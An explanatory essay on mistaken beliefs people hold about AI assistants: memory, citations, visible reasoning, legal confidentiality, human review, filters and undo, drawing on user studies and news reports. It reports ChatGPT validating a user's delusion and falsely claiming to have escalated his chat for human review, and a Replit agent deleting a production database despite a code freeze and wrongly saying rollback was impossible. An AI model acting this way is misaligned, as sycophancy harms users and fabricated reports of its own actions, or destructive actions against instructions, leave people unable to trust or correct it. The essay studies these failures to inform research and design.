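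A user could easily get the wrong impression from OpenAI's documentation about what ChatGPT saves. *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The company's main memory page adds that ChatGPT may also save useful context by itself. ChatGPT sometimes shows a notice when it stores something, but the notice did not appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves.

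Dash and colleagues classed 28% of the memories as containing personal data under European law and 52% as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. They judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had said. An AI model did much of this labelling, and it agreed with human readers 74% of the time on personal data.

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memories in their collection contained health information, a figure that is probably too high. Of those memories, 62% were in a category for age, gender or occupation. The AI model that labelled the memories also gave each one a privacy-risk score, and 82% got the lowest score, which the study defines as no personal health data. Going by the scores, 18% of memories contained health data, slightly less than the 21% of conversations that did.

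They also worry that memory turns a passing complaint into a lasting trait. In one example, which they altered to protect privacy, the stored text says the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A user who recovers may never think to correct it. The examples show that this can happen, but not how often. Symptoms made up 4% of the health disclosures in memory and 16% of those in conversations, so ChatGPT seems to have left most symptoms out of memory.

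Neither audit asked the donors what they thought ChatGPT had stored, so it is unknown how far their beliefs differed from what it had actually stored. Both audits also cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. By September 2026 OpenAI had made the summary the default, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find individual memories in an export. The change also makes it harder for users to look for errors, because the summary may omit details, as OpenAI warns.

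### When a correction does not last

Suppose a bookkeeper notices that an AI assistant has used an old tax rate. She types the new one, and the assistant says it will remember it, so she feels less need to check the rate on the next invoice. If she was in a temporary chat or has memory turned off, the correction won't carry over to later chats, and the assistant may use the old rate again without her noticing.

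The old rate can come back even if the assistant saved the correction. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluations, the 2026 system recalled facts correctly in 82.8% of cases, up from 67.9% a year earlier, and followed users' preferences in 71.3%, up from 55.3%. OpenAI built these tests around situations where memory should matter, so they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, but they show that an assistant with memory can still miss a stored preference fairly often.

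Some corrections can't be stored in memory. A sentence in M can record a fact such as a tax rate. But if the assistant added up the invoice wrongly, a saved note telling it to add carefully doesn't change θ, and it may well make a similar mistake next month. The bookkeeper's correction is also saved only in her own account. If a colleague hears that she has "fixed" the assistant and stops checking the rate, he is relying on a correction that his own assistant never received.

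Changes to a product can break a memory setup that used to work. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person said they used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the move to the new system very disruptive. A user who didn't notice the change would go on assuming that their old instructions still applied.

### When an old chat shapes a new answer

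The opposite mistake is to think that the assistant has forgotten something when it has not. This can lead people to disclose too much. For example, a user might describe a relative's illness in a chat she assumes won't be remembered. People may also not notice that old information is affecting a new answer.

Sometimes the effect is obvious. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has come home from Singapore, asks for a takeaway that is still open, and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. Newer versions handle such cases better, but Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own figure for long-term accuracy as 75.1%, up from 52.2% in 2025.

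*PersistBench* tests for two effects that are harder to spot. In cross-domain leakage, a memory influences an answer on an unrelated subject. In memory-induced sycophancy, the assistant uses stored information about the user to tell them what they want to hear. In interviews by Zhang and colleagues, a combustion researcher described something like leakage, complaining that old questions about combustion kept appearing in unrelated course material. The researcher also believed that memory lasted only within one dialogue window. It is unclear from the interview whether the old questions came from other chats. If they did, the researcher held this belief despite having seen evidence against it.

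Sycophancy matters most when someone wants a second opinion. A user who doubts an answer may ask again in a new chat and take agreement as confirmation. If the product's memory already contains "is keen to leave her job", the second answer is not independent of the first, and her check is weaker than she thinks. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal information below a reply, but OpenAI notes that the list may be incomplete. A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" before it starts is a better way to get a fresh answer.

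Deleting a chat may not delete the memories that came from it, either. ChatGPT has kept memories separately from chats since the feature launched, and OpenAI told users then that they had to delete the memory itself. In the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. Anthropic states that in the current version, memories remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from.

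### Beliefs that became true

In 2023, a user who expected ChatGPT to recall last week's conversation was wrong. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and, a year later, let ChatGPT draw on past chats. Google added recall of past chats to its paid Gemini Advanced plan in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). That August, Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that Claude would look at old chats only when a user asked. Claude now saves topics during a chat without being asked, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for the free, Pro and Max plans.

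These changes made some imagined features real. One woman in the 2023 interviews was reluctant to share her ChatGPT account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the training of her personal model, which did not exist. Today, someone else's chats on her account could affect her answers by adding to its saved memories. But her explanation is still wrong, and it would mislead her in other situations. If she thinks the assistant has trained on her corrections, she may expect it to have become better at a task when it has only stored a note.

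The belief that every chat starts blank used to be accurate, but the same changes made it false for many users. Researchers therefore can't reuse an answer key from 2023 or assume that experienced users are better informed than new ones.

### Five questions that reveal a user's model

Each of these is a prediction task, and the researcher should follow it with "Why?".

1. "You tell the assistant that you want to accept a job offer, and it encourages you. You open a new chat to get a second opinion. Could the first chat affect the answer?" Someone who thinks of memory as a buffer for one dialogue will say no.
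2. "You correct the assistant about your town's recycling rules. Tomorrow a neighbour asks about them from her own account. Will she get the corrected answer?" A confident yes suggests that the user thinks corrections train the model straight away.
3. "The assistant adds up a bill wrongly and you point it out. Is it less likely to make a mistake in next month's bill?" This separates users who think that the assistant stores facts from those who think that it learns skills from them.
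4. "You delete the chat in which you mentioned your divorce. Could a later answer still take it into account?" The right answer depends on the product and on what it saved, so a user who says "it depends" and can explain why probably understands more than one who guesses correctly.
5. "You have never asked the assistant to remember anything. What has it stored about you?" The user can answer first and then open the memory settings to compare. Someone who expects an empty page may be in for a surprise.

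## Checking for false beliefs about fact-checking and sources

Many AI assistants now search the web and link to the pages they find, so users who think an assistant looks things up are often right. Users are more likely to be wrong about what happens after the search. A link beside a statement can lead them to believe that someone or something has checked the statement against the linked page, which gives them less reason to open the page themselves.

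### Four meanings of verification

Suppose a user who takes blood thinners asks an assistant about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The assistant replies that large amounts could increase bleeding, and links to a page. She might assume that the product took one or more of the steps below.

| Step | What the product would have to do | What could still be wrong | Do current products do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
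| Retrieval | Find pages that may be relevant | The model may misread the pages or add something they do not contain. | Often. Copilot in Edge does, and ChatGPT does for some questions. |
| Citation | Attach a link to a statement | The link may be dead or lead to a page on another subject. | Usually, when they search |
| Support test | Compare the statement with the linked page | The page itself may be mistaken. | Not dependably |
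| Source appraisal | Judge whether the page is reliable | The judgement may be poor. | Partly. Search engines rank pages, but a high rank does not mean that a page is right. |

Bad citations suggest that AI products do not reliably check whether the pages they cite support their statements. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. Products have improved since then, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports that a chatbot using GPT-4.1 with web search still gave some dead links.

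Companies can encourage users to believe that an AI product checks the quality of its sources. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) quotes an explanation that Google displays with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In it, Google tells users that "high quality web results" help to "significantly mitigate" problems such as made-up facts. That may be true on average, but a user could easily take it to mean that Google has vetted the page behind each sentence.

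A tester can measure citation quality by collecting 50 cited statements on subjects her users ask about. For each one, she records whether the link works and whether the page is on the right subject, supports the statement and is a source she would trust. A good score shows that the citations are usually sound, but not that the product verified them, since a model can produce sound citations without a separate check.

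### The belief that AI looks up exact answers

In August 2025, the think tank Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, with results weighted to represent the country. They asked what an AI system is doing when it answers a prompt. According to Punya Mishra's blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which analyses the survey's public data, 45% said it was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct answer, that it was guessing the next words from patterns it had learned. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

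The 28% probably overstates how many people knew the answer. The four shares add up to 100%, so no answers were recorded as "not sure", and people guessing at random would choose each option 25% of the time. But guessing cannot explain the 45%, so the database idea evidently appeals to many people, at least when they see it in a list.

Regular users answered almost exactly like everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the correct option. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, so the margin of error for users is around 6 percentage points and the survey could have missed a small difference. Users were also no better at explaining what it means for AI to "hallucinate", or make things up (49% knew, compared with 52% of non-users). The survey did not follow anyone over time, but it gives no sign that using chatbots corrects these beliefs.

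Mishra argues that people who picture AI as a database are likely to trust it too much. The survey did not test this, but the reasoning is plausible, because a database does not normally invent its entries. Steven Schwartz reasoned in roughly this way about his missing court decision.

The survey's correct answer describes a language model used on its own, but many people now encounter AI in search engines. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports that 65% of US adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes. These products do look things up, but "the exact answer" is still wrong. The software finds pages, and the model then writes new text based on them, which can lose an important detail. Asked which country has the most forest per person, the chatbot that Yazan and colleagues used sometimes named French Guiana, which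 does have the most forest per person but is a French territory, not a country.

"Database" is misleading too, since it suggests a collection that somebody maintains and corrects, while a web search can return anyone's page.

A newer survey should therefore name the product and include an option such as "It finds web pages and writes a new answer based on them." A prediction question can then test whether users distinguish finding a page from checking that it supports the answer: "The assistant gives you a figure and links to a government website. Could the figure be missing from that page?" A user who says no probably thinks that the assistant copies its answers from the page or compares them with it. To learn whether users think the assistant also checks how reliable its sources are, the researcher can say that the linked page supports the figure and ask whether the figure could still be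 wrong.

### How Copilot users interpreted citations

The 20 students whom Seymour and colleagues interviewed were largely right that Copilot searched the web, but they were less sure how it chose its sources. Most said it chose them by popularity. Their meanings of popularity included the top search results, the pages with the most visitors, the claim that appeared on the most pages and the answers that earlier users had liked. The students often felt that the sources ought to be authoritative, then doubted on reflection whether Copilot could tell which ones were. One was unsure how an AI would know "if a link is like reputable or not".

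A citation still made an answer credible to most of them, whichever website it pointed to. Seymour and colleagues suggest that students carry this trust over from academic papers, where references usually support the text. The interviews do not show that participants thought Copilot had compared its claims with the pages. Some may have assumed so, and others may have found the answer plausible and not cared enough to look. One participant found it reassuring just to be able to check, and liked citations because they offered "actual data I can trace".

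People did not always reject a claim after discovering that its citation was bad. The participant who had asked about thyme realised that the linked page was about talking to people in distress, but still called the answer correct because bleeding or bruising seemed a logical drawback. They then admitted that the unrelated page might make them wonder whether the answer was true. Keeping an open mind was reasonable, since a true statement can have a bad citation, but the participant was now judging the answer only by how plausible it seemed.

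Participants who planned to check an answer often said they would use a search engine, in many cases the one they believed Copilot had used. This can catch some errors, because someone who reads the pages may notice that the assistant misread one or cited an irrelevant one. But if the top results contain the same mistake as the answer, she may take the repetition as confirmation.

### Who checks when checking is easy

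Seymour and colleagues propose a button that opens the user's question in a search engine. Yazan and colleagues included a similar button in an experiment with 199 participants. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and links. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press "Web Search" to open Google's results, or use any other source. They earned a small bonus for each right answer, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

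Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one page other than an AI tool or AI summary on every question, 54 did so on some questions, and 63 never did. Participants who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to open ordinary web pages. But participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong.

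Hardly anyone used the chatbot's own links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited. Participants who wanted to check ran a search instead. Everyday users probably check less than these participants, who knew the extension was recording them, had money at stake and could see a search button. Many other people had dropped out when asked to install the extension.

Visiting more web pages did not predict more correct answers, but the questions were unusually hard to check. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models got wrong, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five new ones on which sources conflict. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer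 was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, while the researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a basic right. Someone who searched quickly could easily find support for 2000. The result shows that an extra search may not help when the web is confusing, but it is weak evidence about simpler questions.

Yazan and colleagues also recommend consulting other AI tools, because participants who did this more gave more correct answers overall. But their more detailed analysis found that the same participant was no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual. The association appeared only in comparisons between people, perhaps because these tools appeal to people who are better at finding answers. When the chatbot was wrong, consulting other AI tools had no statistically significant association with accuracy.

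The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. Half the participants saw a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the others saw a neutral one. Warmth did not change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), so warmth may increase agreement in general, although Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong.

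### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Li and Aral tested whether links raise trust in AI answers even when the links are broken or invented. They showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. Some participants saw links, not all of them valid, and others saw none. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones.

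Participants were also less willing to share an answer labelled as AI-generated than the same text labelled as an ordinary search result. They trusted it less too, although that difference did not hold in one of the study's robustness tests. People can therefore be wary of AI and still find its answers more convincing when they include links. Links significantly raised trust on three of the nine subjects but had no significant effect on the other six, including vaccines and healthcare.

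Google's explanation of how its AI search works had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, who may have had the least basis for judging its claims.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the links were taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, and one citation raised ratings as much as five. Unlike Li and Aral, the researchers found that participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

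People rarely checked the citations, which may explain this. Each citation was a number in brackets, and participants had to point at it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Someone who never pointed at a number could not tell a random link from a relevant one. Answers whose random links people checked had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. Irrelevant citations therefore seem to stop raising ratings once people look at them.

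Two weaknesses make the increase in trust less certain. Participants who saw citations waited slightly longer for answers because the links had to be fetched, and this delay might itself have made the answers seem more considered. When comparing zero, one and five citations, the researchers also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

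Kim and colleagues present the best evidence in favour of citations. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with replies from a fictional AI called Theta, and varied whether the reply was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones.

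Participants in the same experiment were also more confident in their answers when they saw sources, and thought the replies were better justified. More trust can therefore accompany better judgement, so the ratings in the other two experiments show only that people respond to the appearance of support, not that citations cause overreliance. Kim and colleagues took their sources from real AI products. In their earlier think-aloud study of 16 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information. Citations probably help most when they are relevant and people read them.

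Participants in the three experiments were not asked what they thought the product had done to verify its answer. In a follow-up, researchers could show people a cited answer and ask, "Has anything compared this statement with the linked page?" If those who say yes open fewer links, the false belief would be associated with less checking. A better experiment would correct the belief for a random half of the participants and test whether they then open more links than the other half.

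### Visible thinking and searching

Many products also show text while they work, such as Copilot's messages about what it is searching for or a summary of the model's reasoning. An accurate search message is evidence that the product retrieved pages, but it does not show that the product checked its answer against them.

Reasoning models generate a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, often going back over earlier steps. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of diagrams of these traces, one participant said a diagram had revealed "a part that is doing the verification". Rechecking a calculation can catch mistakes, but a model that rereads its own text has not consulted an outside source. Other participants became more doubtful when they saw the model hesitate and repeat its checks.

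*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested the effect of showing people an AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 people predicted whether an employer would hire each candidate. They first decided alone, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Some saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", while others watched the AI's reasoning appear word by word. In the second half, participants also received each candidate's personality score, which had the most weight in the correct decision. The researchers told them the AI did not have this score.

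Participants who saw the spinner agreed with the AI in 77.3% of these second-half decisions. Showing the reasoning raised this to 81.3% for a short version and 81.7% for a longer one. It also reduced the benefit of knowing the personality score. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points between the two halves for the spinner group, but by only 16.2 with short reasoning and 15.0 with long. Participants knew exactly what information the AI lacked, so visible reasoning can persuade people even when they have no false belief about this limit.

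In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked separately at right and wrong answers. They showed high-school graduates eight hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different supporting text. The percentages for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

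| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative", but their results fit that description poorly. Showing people the full trace, rather than the answer alone, raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 2. Summaries, which the largest companies show, made little difference to either. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The study gives some support for showing arguments on both sides, but only weak evidence that summaries of reasoning mislead people.

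The content of the display may matter more than its length. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before giving advice. One version of the message described "relying on evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", and participants saw this version as trustworthy and competent. The chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions in every version, so the message did not reflect any extra research. A user could reasonably conclude from the message that the chatbot had consulted studies, but the experiment did not test whether participants believed this.

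Users can also take a delay as a sign that an AI is working. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research in which the message "Analyzing your request..." made a system seem more trustworthy, and other research in which users of image generators thought longer waits meant the AI was "thinking harder". But longer waits do not always help. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that answers did worse when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually, but that slowing the gradual display had no added benefit. Users may see gradual text as a sign of effort or find it easier to read.

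Even people who read a model's reasoning may judge it by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and they often missed flaws in its reasoning. Showing the reasoning is therefore a weak safeguard for users who already find the answer plausible.

### When relying on a cited answer is reasonable

A user who accepts a cited answer without opening the link may be acting reasonably. If an assistant has given her good recipes and opening hours for months, checking every answer would probably take more time than she loses to the occasional error. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that almost 90% of the messages in information-seeking chats contain a claim worth checking, so nobody could check them all. Too much doubt is also a problem. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a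 question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

Experiments can also make sensible habits look careless. Yazan and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong, as did Palod and colleagues. Someone whose usual assistant is nearly always right would do badly in either study if she kept the same habits, but that does not mean she should change them when using her own assistant.

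This defence depends on the product's record of being right, and a citation adds less to that record than users may think. How much it adds depends on whether citations appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds of being right, given a citation = odds before × P(citation | right) / P(citation | wrong)

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. If it attaches links to 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, an answer with a link has about a 91% chance of being right. If it attaches links to every answer, the chance stays at 90%. A user who thinks that the product cites pages only after testing them would treat the link as much stronger evidence. Opening the link is more informative, because a made-up statement is much less likely to appear on the page.

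An assistant's good record is also a poor guide to how it will handle a different kind of question. The study by Yazan and colleagues included a question about which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, but the correct answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India. An assistant could handle hundreds of simple questions well and still miss a detail like "single" or "man-eating", and its reply would have the same confident tone and working links as usual.

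The Copilot users said they check anything with real consequences, which is sensible if they do. The user who takes blood thinners should open the page about thyme and see whether it mentions bleeding. She should then ask a pharmacist, who does not depend on the same search results.

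## Checking for false beliefs about filters, human review, confidentiality and undo

A user who doubts a cited answer can open the link, but she will find it much harder to learn who reads her chats, what a filter lets through or whether she could recover a deleted file. People often discover that a safeguard is missing only when they need it.

### Confidentiality and health privacy law

Some people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health assume that the law protects the conversation as it would a session with a therapist. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA applies only to certain healthcare providers and businesses that work with them. It doesn't cover most general-purpose chatbots, but it may well cover one that a hospital supplies to its patients, so coverage depends on the deployment.

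Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Seven participants thought laws such as HIPAA governed their chats. One reasoned that a chatbot with "a database of research" should also have the relevant laws and procedures. Another had signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed the terms she had accepted for ChatGPT contained the same promise.

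A belief that the law protects health chats with a chatbot can be hard to tell from a wish that it did. One man said he would "definitely" expect chatbots to follow the same health privacy laws as a counsellor, because the information is just as sensitive, and that it "should all be" under the same protection. Someone could say this while knowing that the law is different. A survey should therefore ask separately whether the law protects these chats and whether it ought to.

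Seventeen of the 21 had only vague ideas of how companies store or use their data, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. A vague idea is not necessarily false. A user who says she doesn't know who can read her chats is not relying on an imagined safeguard, and she may be more careful than someone who feels sure they know.

Users can prevent harm from a loss of confidentiality mainly by deciding what to leave out before they press "send". Ten of the 21 participants took precautions. Several removed names and dates, and one asked the chatbot to tell her story as if it were about a 65-year-old woman in a book. The eleven who took none included both participants described above as believing in legal protection, but one of them said she cared about getting help right away, so she might have disclosed just as much if she had known the law. The man who expected the same protection as with a counsellor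 did take precautions, including a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but does not stop the chatbot's company from storing what he types. The interviews are good evidence that the false belief exists, but weak evidence that it makes people disclose more.

A second study suggests that correct beliefs may not change behaviour much either. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The research ran for six months, and eight participants kept a diary for four weeks. Participants told chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because a chatbot does not judge them. Vecchione and colleagues point out that these chats feel private but lack matching legal protection, since courts can demand them and companies' terms may allow the companies to share the data or train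 on it. Participants who knew more about this were not reliably more worried or careful. Many had no affordable alternative, and one said that if the company was going to use her data anyway, she might as well benefit.

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that telling users about the risks does little for people who lack other options. This is convincing for participants who already understood the risks, but less so for someone who mistakenly thinks HIPAA applies, because she has never weighed a risk she doesn't know about. Both samples are too small to show which kind of user is more common.

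A well-informed choice can become outdated when a product changes. Several of these participants preferred Claude because Anthropic said at the time that it would not link data across sessions. Claude's memory now links data across sessions by default on most personal plans, so anyone who still uses Claude for that reason should recheck the settings.

### Which companies receive the data

A chatbot can also pass personal details to other services. Wang and colleagues had 21 participants start booking a hotel with ChatGPT, which used a plugin from the travel site Expedia, and with Gemini, which used Google Hotels. Participants then drew a diagram of where their data went.

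For ChatGPT, all 21 participants described data passing between themselves, ChatGPT and Expedia, and left out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. For Gemini, 12 included Google. Only 5 participants had privacy concerns about ChatGPT, compared with 20 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues think Expedia's logo contributed to this difference, because it gave people a familiar explanation of where their details were going. If so, the logo may have drawn attention away from OpenAI, even though it correctly identified Expedia as a recipient.

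The drawings don't prove that participants thought OpenAI received nothing. Some may have regarded ChatGPT and OpenAI as the same thing and seen no need to draw both. Google's reputation may also explain much of the difference in concern, since several participants already associated the company with advertising and data collection. All of them used invented personal details, so they risked little in either case. A follow-up question could separate these explanations: "After you book the hotel through ChatGPT, which companies could have a copy of your messages?"

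One participant guessed that Google kept his details in a different database from the chatbot's, which "might be more secure". A user who acted on this guess would be trusting a safeguard that the participant had made up while trying to explain the product.

### Human review

Some users wrongly believe that nobody will ever read their chats. One person whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said of her data, "No one's really using it". Other users wrongly believe that someone is watching and will step in if things go badly. People at OpenAI and Google do read some chats, but a user in trouble cannot count on anyone reading hers in time to help.

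ChatGPT itself told Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that human review was under way. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the chatbot convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. The conversation lasted more than 300 hours and a million words. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, believed these claims for about three weeks before Google's Gemini helped him reject them.

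Brooks then tried to get ChatGPT to report what had happened. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later told him that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". The first reply was an empty commitment, a promise to do something the deployment had no way to do. The second was fabricated compliance, a false claim that it had been done.

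Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who spent four years at OpenAI, read all the chats with Brooks's permission and published his analysis in October 2025. He knew that ChatGPT had lacked this ability when he worked there, but its replies were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added it since. OpenAI confirmed to him that it had not. According to Futurism, Adler also pointed out that ChatGPT cannot see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

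Brooks has since sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* sets out his allegations and quotes more of the exchange. When he asked for proof that ChatGPT was reporting itself, it listed the categories of harm under which it had supposedly logged the conversation and said that OpenAI's teams would "review this session manually". The list made the claim more believable, but it also came from ChatGPT. Evidence of a real report would have to come from outside the chat, such as an e-mail from the company.

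It is unclear how much the false claims weakened Brooks's own efforts. He was suspicious enough to ask for proof, and he also wrote to OpenAI's support team. He alleges that it took several e-mails to get a reply from a person, who acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". According to Adler, the support team's answers were mostly generic or irrelevant, including advice on personalisation settings, and the team did not pass the case to safety staff. A less persistent user might have stopped after ChatGPT's first assurance, and OpenAI would then have received no report.

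OpenAI told Nolan that the chats were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. In the statement Nolan quotes, OpenAI does not address the false claims about escalation.

Adler believes that many people know AI makes mistakes but still hope that humans are "watching the system and catching the worst edge cases". This is an informed impression, and he did not survey anyone. Two prediction questions could test it:

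- "You write something that suggests you are in danger. Will a person at the company know about it within an hour?"
- "You ask the chatbot to report a problem to the company, and it says that it has. Has the company received anything?"

Researchers should ask users whether employees can read their chats and, separately, whether employees would intervene. A user may correctly say that employees can read her chats but wrongly infer that one of them would notice an emergency.

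### Filters

Chatbot filters differ in what content they cover, how much of it they detect and how they respond, such as by blocking the reply, making it more cautious or alerting someone. A parent might know that her son's account has a filter for sensitive topics and still be wrong about how much it catches or whether it will alert her. OpenAI does not guarantee that its setting for sensitive content will make every reply suitable.

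OpenAI had built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, that could detect when ChatGPT was agreeing with a user too readily, but this did not lead to any action in Brooks's case. Adler applied them to one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. According to the complaint, they flagged 83% of those messages for excessive validation and 86% for unwavering agreement. The rates varied between conversations, and a flag does not prove that a message did harm. But Adler concluded that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Someone who had heard that OpenAI could detect such replies might reasonably have assumed that it was also using this ability to protect users.

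Refusals can also lead users to believe that a product has broader protections than it does. The complaint cites ChatGPT's refusal to supply the full text of a copyrighted book, and alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of Brooks's conversations. A user who has seen ChatGPT refuse a request for copyrighted text knows that it restricts some content, but has learned little about what it does when a conversation is feeding a delusion.

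A filter may also act too late. Nolan describes a man in a mental health crisis who told ChatGPT that he planned violence. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, and the safety filters activated only later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can become less reliable in long chats. A parent who gets a careful answer to one worrying question may conclude that the filter works, but that test doesn't show how it behaves after three hours of chatting.

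These cases show what filters did but don't measure what people expected. Kwesi and colleagues came closer to measuring expectations by interviewing 21 people, nine of whom wanted chatbots to recognise when a conversation was about mental health and then offer a privacy warning or a temporary chat. People who ask for a feature probably think it is missing, so these nine were unlikely to be relying on it. But the participants were all adults talking mainly about privacy, so their answers can't show what a parent thinks an age setting blocks or what a teacher thinks a school's filter will report.

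A researcher could describe a few situations to parents, such as a 14-year-old asking for a very strict diet, saying that life feels pointless, or asking for help with an essay about a massacre. For each, the parent predicts whether the product will answer normally, answer cautiously, refuse, or alert her. The essay is included because some parents may think that a filter blocks more than it does. The researcher can then compare the predictions with the company's documentation and with tests on an account that has the same age and settings. The researcher would need to repeat each test, because the same request may get a cautious answer one day and an ordinary one the next.

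Whether the parent expects an alert is especially important for oversight. If she expects one from a product that never sends alerts, she will take silence as a sign that all is well, and will have less reason to ask her child how things are going than if she knew no alert would come.

### An undo that existed and a freeze that did not

AI agents act on files, accounts and databases, so the most important beliefs about them are about what the agent can change and whether anyone can undo those changes. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data.

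According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway and added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

The freeze was therefore an imagined safeguard. Lemkin also nearly overlooked the rollback feature, and if he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could still recover. The product's documentation might not have made clear whether a rollback would restore a production database. The Stack quotes a description in which a rollback includes "any database changes" but affects the "development environment", where programmers build and test.

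Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, as Tom's Hardware reports, and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. Before these changes, Lemkin's protection depended on the agent following an instruction.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

An instruction such as "change nothing" is part of the text the model receives. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but the model may misapply it or generate the action anyway. Software outside the model enforces permissions. When the agent tries to delete a database, that software checks whether the agent's login allows this and refuses if it doesn't, regardless of what the model generates.

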